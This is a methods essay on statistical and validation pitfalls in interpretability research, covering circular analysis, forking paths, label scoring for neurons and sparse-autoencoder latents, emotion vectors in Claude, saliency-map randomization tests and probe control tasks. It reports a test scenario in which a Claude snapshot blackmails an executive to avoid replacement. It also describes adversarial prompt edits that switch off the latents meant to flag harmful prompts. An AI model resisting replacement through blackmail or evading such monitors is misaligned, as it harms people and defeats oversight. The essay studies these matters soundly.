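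Nobody knows the right answers to the nine hypotheses, so we can't tell from the study how many of the findings were false. It does show that a single yes-or-no result depends heavily on who did the analysis. Disagreement varies between fields. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams analyzed the same social-science data. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 17% significantly positive, and neither the researchers' competence nor their prior beliefs explained the difference. Results were more consistent in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which compared 38 analyses of another kind of brain scan. At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the group of people scanned.

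### Choosing and testing on the same data

Circular analysis, also known as double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows how misleading this can be, using fMRI recordings of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the recordings to select the voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the recordings in half and trained a classifier on one half to predict which judgment the person was making. It was right more than 90% of the time on the other half.

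Kriegeskorte and colleagues got equivalent results when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. Splitting the data did not prevent this, because the researchers had already used both halves to pick the voxels. Among many thousands of noisy voxels, some will happen to differ between the conditions in the same way in both halves, and the selection keeps those. The original analysis had made the effects of judgment type and object type look equally convincing. When the researchers selected voxels on independent data, accuracy for the type of judgment fell to the chance level of 50%, as it did on the random numbers. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant.

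Testing a hypothesis on the same data used to select voxels can produce false findings, even when the selection is statistically valid. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a proper correction for multiple comparisons, and then used the same data to test whether the selected voxels responded more to A than to B. The test found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, at a threshold where about 5 would be expected. Voxels at the edge of the region were selected partly because noise had raised their response to A.

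Of 134 fMRI papers from 2008 in five leading journals, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't think all 57 were wrong in their main claims, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to those claims. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results", because it makes data look more like the hypothesis. It can also arise gradually. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they forget which came first.

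An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by picking the fifty latents that best distinguish honest from deceptive prompts before splitting those prompts into training and test sets for a probe on the latents. The probe's test accuracy would be too high even if the dictionary contained nothing about deception.

### The forks in an interpretability study

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain latent makes a model produce deceptive answers. The study behind this claim involves at least eight choices, and a colleague could defend either option in every row:

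| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | middle of the network | near the end |
| Token position | last token | average over all tokens |
| Prompt template | a direct question | a role-play |
| Kind of ablation | set the latent to zero | set it to its average |
| Metric | probability of the deceptive answer | how often the model gives it |
| Threshold | any activation above zero | the top 1% of activations |
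| Dictionary size | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
| Random seed | the first one trained | the one with the best reconstruction |

Eight choices with two options each give 2⁸ = 256 possible studies, and real studies have more options. Researchers have found that circuits can also change with choices like these.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is unusually open about how its analysis changed. Boltz-1 predicts protein structure, and the study tests whether stable latents are easier to interpret. The researchers first compared the most and least stable latents, matched on how often they were active, and found no difference in interpretability. They then realized that the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency range where almost no latents were interpretable. A broader sample did show a correlation, but partly because latents for single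 amino acids were both stable and interpretable by construction. The researchers then settled on a sample of less active latents.

Each of these steps is sensible, but the final design exists because the earlier ones failed, so a p-value from it doesn't have its usual meaning. A reader can allow for this only because the paper discloses it. To score each latent, a judge had to pick which of five protein segments didn't belong, and the researchers called the latent interpretable if the judge was right at least half the time. The paper also reports that 61 of 141 latents would have passed a looser criterion, a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would account for about seven of those 61.

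Consider a researcher who tries three layers, two token positions and three kinds of ablation, which makes 18 variants. If there is no effect and the variants are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

In practice, the chance of at least one false positive will be lower, because the variants use the same prompts and the same network. If the prompts happen to make a latent look important at layer 10, they will probably do so at layer 11 as well. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of false positives, 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, but it concentrates them in fewer studies, each with more of them. If the 18 variants amounted to six groups of three nearly identical ones, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. Similarly, in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, three tests on two related outcomes gave a rate of 9.5%, compared with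 the 14% that three independent tests would have given.

Correlation between variants also makes false findings look solid. If a researcher reports that an effect appeared in 12 of 18 variants, a single coincidence in the prompts could have produced all 12 results, so they may not be independent confirmations.

Shuffling handles correlated tests better than Bonferroni does. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "honest" and "deceptive" among the prompts, repeats the entire search over all variants and latents, and records the best result. After several hundred shuffles, the recorded results show how strong the best result tends to be by chance. This accounts only for choices that the researcher can write into the code, which excludes decisions such as abandoning a design because its groups turned out to be uninterpretable.

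*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) considers a stricter threshold, sensitivity analyses (which show how the result changes under other reasonable choices), preregistration, and giving up this kind of hypothesis testing.

### Fresh data and its limits

A researcher can explore freely in one part of the data if another part remains untouched. However many latents, layers and metrics the researcher tried, the choice among them can't have exploited chance patterns in the held-out data. If the researcher then tests only one latent on the held-out prompts, with the whole analysis fixed beforehand, an ordinary threshold of 0.05 is valid again and the estimated effect size is no longer inflated. Testing all 819 chance hits would require another correction, because about 41 of them would pass a second time.

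But the held-out data has to be independent. If the exploratory and held-out prompts use the same sentence pattern and the same twenty names, a coincidence involving one of the names will show up in both. And a researcher who checks the held-out prompts, adjusts the method and checks again is now using them for exploration too. Researchers can then write new prompts, which are much cheaper than new brain scans.

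A large dataset can make even a tiny correlation statistically significant. A correlation of 0.01 is useless for almost any purpose, but over a million independent passages it has a p-value of about 10⁻²³ and would survive any correction in this section. Corrections remove findings that are due to chance, and with enough data chance may be the least likely explanation. They can't detect whether a finding has been attributed to the wrong source or given the wrong name.

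*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports several correlations, at p < 0.05, between sentiment and the activations of a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from movie reviews. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should eliminate these, but it wouldn't help with strong results that appear in both random and trained networks.

A statistically sound association may also be a poor guide to what a latent does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select latents on 7,063 prompts, then measured their effects on a separate 1,755. In one example, the model Gemma-2-9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent with the strongest statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it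 from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues say they picked this example after seeing the overall results. Across the latents they selected, the effect of a small change to a latent was typically only a few percent of what a regression on ordinary text implied.

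## Tests of the labels given to neurons and latents

A researcher can use fresh data and every statistical correction to show that a latent is more active in passages about deception, and still be wrong to label it "deception". The latent might respond only to lies told in courtrooms, for example. A label implies both that the latent is active where the label fits and that it is inactive elsewhere, and most checks test one of these claims much better than the other.

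### How a language model writes and scores a label

A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model read each latent's top passages and write its label. A scoring model then uses the label to make predictions about other passages, in one of three main ways.

In *simulation*, the scoring model reads the label and a passage and predicts how active the latent is at every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the true activations f:

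r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here f̄ and s̄ are the averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

*Detection* takes less compute, because the scoring model only has to decide from the label whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. The researcher mixes passages where the latent is active with passages where it isn't, and counts the correct answers. In *fuzzing*, the scoring model sees passages with some words highlighted and judges whether those words activate the latent. In some passages, the researcher highlights words that don't. Suppose a latent is active on the word "shall" in contracts and has the label "legal contracts". The label would do well in detection but worse in fuzzing, because it doesn't distinguish "shall" from the other words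 in a contract.

Latents from transformers with random weights can score well, so a high score doesn't show that training produced the latent. Scores also depend heavily on which passages the researcher picks.

### A label that fits only the strongest activations

Imagine a latent that responds to quantities with a unit, such as "5 km" or "200 mg", and most strongly to doses of medicine. In a million passages, it is active in 10,000:

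| Peak activation | Active passages | Of these, passages that mention a dose |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 40 | 38 |
| 6 to 8 | 260 | 156 |
| 4 to 6 | 1,700 | 340 |
| 0 to 4 | 8,000 | 320 |
| Total | 10,000 | 854 |

The label "medication doses" fits less than 9% of the passages that activate the latent, but it looks excellent if we read only the top twenty, because nearly all of them will mention a dose. If 2,000 of the million passages mention a dose, the latent is also inactive in 1,146 passages that the label fits, perhaps because they say "two tablets" and give no unit.

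For some latents, weak activations may be mostly interference from other features, so the label only needs to fit the strong ones. The researcher can check by reading a sample from every row. Interference would be a reasonable explanation if the weaker passages had nothing in common, but here nearly all of them contain a quantity. They also account for most of the latent's total activation. The top row contributes just over 1% if each passage is counted at the midpoint of its range.

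### One BERT neuron and several datasets

A label can also depend on the dataset that the top passages come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron in BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same neuron may appear to represent different concepts in different datasets.

They found the same effect for linear combinations of activations, which correspond to directions in activation space. Studying directions instead of single neurons, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders, therefore doesn't by itself protect against the effect.

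Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. If similar sentences have similar activations, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. The other cause is that a typical dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A dataset of novels and one of encyclopedia articles will have different clusters of sentences at the far end of the same direction, and an annotator will label them differently.

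One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels may escape the illusion because they are based on the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Varied text also doesn't address weaker activations, which the study left for later work.

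### Errors in confident explanations

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored them by simulation. Only 0.6% of the neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested a random 300 of these high-scoring explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

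Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list twenty words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one into a sentence. The neuron being explained was active on 64% of these words and phrases (its precision). One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues also searched a large body of text for words that did activate each neuron, and only 50% of these fit the explanation (its recall).

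The explanations clearly contained some information. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. The difference from random was smaller for groups of neurons. A probe that combined 16 neurons with similar explanations had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one that combined 16 random neurons.

OpenAI's researchers had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant an explanation covered most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which is a harder test. But their results also expose a weakness in the original score, which used just ten passages: five with the strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but the error is visible only if one of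 the random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages do, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the error 99.5% of the time. The label "medication doses" would do equally well, because the latent's top five passages would probably all mention a dose, and there is only a 5% chance that any of the five random passages would activate the latent.

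Among the 300 explanations, those with higher simulation scores were no more accurate (the correlation with F1 was −0.1). But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, so we can't tell from this whether the score is useless in general.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their labels implied. For example, they ran the model on a prompt about the year after 2023, replaced some neurons' activations with those from a prompt about the year after 2000, and checked whether the answer became 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones, except when the labels were about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered.

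Some labels are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark, so a scoring model and a reader may apply it differently.

### Two sanity checks for label scores

If a bad label can get a high score, researchers need a way to test the score itself. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by writing each as a function of two lists, one of how active a neuron is on each input and one of whether the label fits that input.

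The first example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Recall is the share of the active pictures that fit the label, and it is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, and it is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so IoU is the only one of the three scores that is highest for "pet" alone.

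The sanity checks generalize this example. The *missing labels test* deletes a random half of the inputs that a correct label applies to, which makes the label too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the label applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad. Both changes make the label worse, so a reliable score should go down. Oikarinen and colleagues count a score as passing if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons on both tests, with both real and idealized neurons.

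It is easy to work out what happens to a rare latent. Suppose one is active on 50 of 100,000 inputs and has a perfect label. Deleting half the labels leaves 25, and doubling them gives 100:

| Score | Perfect label | Half deleted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99975 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
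| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and latent agree, hardly changes when labels are missing or wrongly added, because on almost every input the latent is inactive and the label doesn't apply. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones. It drops when labels are missing, but hardly changes when the label is wrongly applied to fifty of the 99,950 inactive inputs. IoU, F1 and correlation give little or no weight to inputs where the latent is inactive and the label doesn't apply, so they drop in both cases.

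Oikarinen and colleagues traced most of the failures to rare concepts. When a concept applied to more than a tenth of the inputs, nearly every score passed the extra labels test, and the failures appeared as concepts became rarer. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, because their training pushes latents to activate rarely.

Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists), IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Several popular methods failed. One of them, showing people the top-activating inputs and asking whether they fit the label, measures only recall, which never fell in the extra labels test. Researchers like this method because they don't have to label inactive inputs, but those inputs would show when a label is too broad.

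Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample. But when half the inputs came from the strongest activations, as in OpenAI's scoring method, the correlation fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra labels test. Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders used rank correlation on a similar mixture, and that version failed both tests. Detection has the same weakness if the researcher mixes equal numbers of active and randomly chosen inactive passages, because the share of correct answers then estimates balanced accuracy. A broad label would find it harder to score well on detection if the inactive passages closely resembled the active ones.

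Oikarinen and colleagues also ran an experiment on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They scored every neuron with every label and measured how well each scoring method ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 on a random sample of inputs but 0.66 on the mixture with top activations, and recall scored 0.67. The results may differ for neurons in hidden layers, since few of them have a single correct label.

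Passing both checks is a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passes, for instance, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can change the score greatly, even though the neuron still responds to the same things. The checks also concern only which inputs activate a neuron, so a label could score perfectly without indicating what the neuron does to the output.

### Coffee, coffins and synonyms

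*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined labels that other researchers already use. The language model o4-mini had written these labels for the latents of public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

Ronge and colleagues reproduced much of what Anthropic had reported for its own models. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They also tried steering, which means strengthening or weakening a latent while the model generates text. When they strengthened the coffee latent, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

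Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". It apparently responds to the letters "coff", which the tokenizer treats as a unit. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model replaced "coffin" with words such as "casket". The latent has a clear meaning, which the steering experiment supports, but its label is wrong. Similarly, a latent labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active when a photographer adjusted the exposure of a picture.

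Latents with differently worded labels may not themselves differ. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee, including one about cafés and one about wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label and measured the activity of all five latents on every term. The matching latent was the most active on only two of the five lists. The wine-and-coffee latent was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active in "cup of poison". Elsewhere, a latent labeled as referring to climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

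We can't tell from these selected examples how common such errors are. The 32 dictionaries contain about a million latents, so a search for bad labels, or for good ones, was certain to find some. Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern if people want to rely on labels for safety. That is reasonable for a system that depends on any given label being correct, but less so for a researcher who treats labels as first guesses and tests the few that matter. The paper's steering results are also hard to interpret. Slightly strengthening a tennis latent changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger push changed it to tennis. The model's word choice is partly random, so a single continuation could change for reasons unrelated to the latent's meaning.

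A label may also hold for ordinary text but fail on text altered to break it. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for tiny changes to a prompt that would alter which latents were active. Changing a single token often replaced most of the active latents, and it could switch off about 90% of the latents chosen as targets. Probes on the model's own activations still detected the broad concept, such as whether the prompt was harmful, almost as often as before, with a drop of at most 4.5 percentage points.

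Even without hostile intent, replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active latents. It did not switch off any of the very strongest ones that Li and colleagues had selected, so the changes must have been among weaker latents. This result is therefore less damaging to labels that describe only strong activations. The deliberate attacks are more serious for monitoring, because a prompt could keep its harmful meaning while the latent that is supposed to indicate harm stays inactive. The probes are a rather coarse check, though, because a prompt can remain recognizably harmful while its more specific content changes, and some changes in the latents could reflect that.

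### Emotion names for directions in Claude

Labeling a latent "coffee" when it represents "coff" does little harm. Names such as "desperate" and "afraid" matter more, because people may draw conclusions from them about what kind of thing a model is. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines 171 such names in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

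They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion word, in which a character feels that emotion. They then recorded the model's activations on the stories and calculated an "emotion vector":

(average activation over the stories for this emotion) − (average over all emotions)

The researchers chose the name before they computed the direction, as with a probe, so nobody had to guess a theme from a list of passages. But stories about desperate people may have other things in common, such as debts and deadlines, and an average over those stories would include those too. "Urgent" and "bankrupt" were among the output tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most.

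Sofroniew and colleagues used several controls against misleading names for their emotion vectors. They removed from the vectors the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion. Their main findings were the same without this step. They also searched a large body of other text for the passages that activated each vector most, and these passages illustrated the expected emotion.

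Other controls tested whether the vectors merely detect emotional words. Twelve prompts described situations without naming the emotion. In one, the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The vectors generally matched the intended emotions, although "loving" was active for all twelve, perhaps because the model was preparing a kind reply. In the most precise test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. A detector of frightening words could not produce this difference, because only the number changed.

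However, the dose test doesn't rule out the label "danger". The user in the prompt is cheerful, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activation as the model's assessment of the situation, which "danger" would describe just as well as "terrified". One could test the two labels by comparing the activation on a calm account of something dangerous with the activation on a frightened account of something harmless.

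The researchers also tested the labels by steering. They had the model repeatedly choose between two activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. They then added an emotion vector while the model read about half of the activities, with the rest as a control. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. In a test scenario where an earlier snapshot of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common and strengthening "calm" made it less common. These effects fit the labels, though they might also fit "urgency" or "pressure".

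Three months before the emotion study appeared, Ronge and colleagues objected more generally to names of this kind in their work on sparse autoencoders. They argue that being able to describe a feature in human terms doesn't show that it corresponds to a concept people use, or that the description captures what the feature does in the computation. They also warn that researchers who expect to find human concepts will notice the impressive examples and underestimate the rest. Applied to Claude, the objection would be that the researchers chose 171 human words, built a direction for each, and were bound to end up with a map of human emotions.

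Part of the emotion study's evidence is open to this objection. The vectors are arranged much as psychologists have found emotions to be arranged in people, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions at opposite ends of the main axis. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that a simple program that represents words by their meanings would give a similar result. They also don't think emotions have a special status in the model, since the same method could produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness.

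They reply mainly by limiting what the names mean. They use "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behavior that resemble those of a person with the emotion, and that depend on internal representations of the emotion's concept. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything, and that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in a brain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a reason to expect such representations, since training pushes a model to act like a character with human characteristics. The Luo Lab at Stanford, commenting on the study, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

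This reply is effective against the charge that the researchers attributed feelings to a machine, but less so against the objection that "desperate" may be the wrong concept. Only further comparisons with rival names can settle that objection. Sofroniew and colleagues did reject one promising name, however. They trained a probe to read a character's underlying emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right one of 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues, and they did not claim to have found a lasting emotional state.

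## Tests on randomized networks: saliency maps and probes

A label can describe a latent's activations accurately even if training had nothing to do with them. A researcher can check for this by repeating the whole analysis on the same network with random weights and seeing whether the finding still appears.

Researchers tried this on probes early on, but the best-known version of the test comes from work on image classifiers.

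### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the score S for the chosen class would change if pixel xᵢ changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Guided backpropagation does the same calculation but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, and its maps look much cleaner.

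A clear saliency map can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may conclude that the network recognized the bird by its shape, even though the outline was already in the photograph.

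In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output, until none remained. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. They also randomized single layers and left the others trained. Finally, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right by memorizing them, but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains how images relate to labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on the true labels.

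The gradient maps changed substantially in these tests. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same in the weight tests, even when every weight was random, so they can't show what a network learned or why it makes mistakes.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", give each pixel a positive or negative value, and their results depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs when comparing maps. When they ignored the signs, the maps still resembled the originals after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and a viewer could still make out the bird. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the originals fell to zero almost immediately.

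An image is still visible in a random network's saliency map because both methods roughly multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out.

Edges appear in saliency maps for another reason. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one layer, which slides a 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to it at the positions where the filter's result was positive. In a patch of uniform gray, the results are all positive or all negative, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some results are positive and others aren't, so the gradient changes. This happens with any filter, including a random one.

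### The choice of task and similarity measure

Guided backpropagation may have failed partly because of the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network that passes on the shape of its input may lead to the same map. That match would not show that the method is insensitive to the network.

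They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map would look different. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso in the trained network but both halves of the picture in a random one. The plain gradient also passed. The evidence is mainly example maps, which readers must compare by eye.

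Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network. They worry that the randomization test is too weak when done properly, because both methods pass and the test can't distinguish between them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 paper, concludes more narrowly that a failure shows only that the architecture alone can produce pictures that look like explanations for that method and task. This is still a serious problem for someone using the method on ordinary photographs, because a map that a random network could have produced gives them no information about training.

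*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from the contradiction that guided backpropagation does badly under randomization but well in an occlusion test. In that test, the researcher blurs the patches that a map rates as most important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation was better than the plain gradient at identifying the patches that mattered.

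One reason is the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including SSIM, which compares small patches of two images. If two patches A and B have the same variance s² and their covariance is c, the relevant part of the formula is

(2c + C) / (2s² + C)

where C is a small constant. For identical patches, c equals s² and the result is 1. For unrelated noise, c is zero and the result is close to zero. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that printed fresh random noise every time would get an excellent score. Gradients in these networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps them pass.

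Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should stay similar after some randomization. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomized layers above them can't respond to it either, so the lake should be dark in the maps from before and after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized the weights of a single layer in one such network, the network's scores for 1,000 categories remained clearly correlated with the original scores. Since the network still behaved much as before, an accurate map of it should change little.

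They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Their arguments apply mainly to partly randomized networks, so they don't explain why guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map when every weight is random. Yona and Greenfeld's point about the task might explain that result.

Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the input upward could avoid some of these problems, because it removes the strong early activations. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for a new method with randomization in both directions. The method's maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomized.

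### Control tasks for probes

With a probe, the labels can be randomized too. A probe is a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from its labeled examples rather than what the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this by training the probe on a task that has nothing to do with language.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads the activation at each word and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a preposition and "quickly" always a plural noun. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They then calculated

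selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Here are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorize nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo's activations are organized by part of speech. Making such probes much smaller helped, while dropout, the usual way of restraining them, didn't reliably help.

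Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had a selectivity of 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for untrained layers applied to ELMo's word vectors. The probe's accuracy on the second layer was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first and barely above the 96.3% for the untrained layers, so accuracy alone would imply that training the second layer added little. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe must have relied on something else that the layer had learned.

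High selectivity may be a sign that the activations encode the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says, but it doesn't show where the information came from. Untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6, and much of the information in them must have been in the word vectors.

Other researchers object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, where the best strategy is pure memorization. The two tasks may therefore differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the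 assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe, because activations contain information about which word is present, which helps with any task where the word determines the answer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) addresses the same problem by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorizes needs a long description, so the researcher doesn't have to find the right probe size by trial and error.

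Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would let the model give the right answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes for the layers in the main analysis did better than their controls, so position alone can't explain their scores. The average difference was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

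### The Monte Carlo test

Control tasks change the labels and leave the network alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general test that can change either, and turns the comparison into a p-value. For a probe and random weights, the steps are:

1. Train a probe on the trained network's activations and record its accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Give the network new random weights, train a new probe in exactly the same way, and record its accuracy.
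3. Repeat step 2 until there are B random networks, each with its own score.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

Suppose B = 100, the observed accuracy is 80%, and three of the random networks reach 80% or more. Then p = (1 + 3) / 101 ≈ 0.040. If four do, p = 5/101 ≈ 0.0495, barely significant at 0.05, and if five do, p = 6/101 ≈ 0.059. If none do, p = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099, the smallest value possible with 100 random networks.

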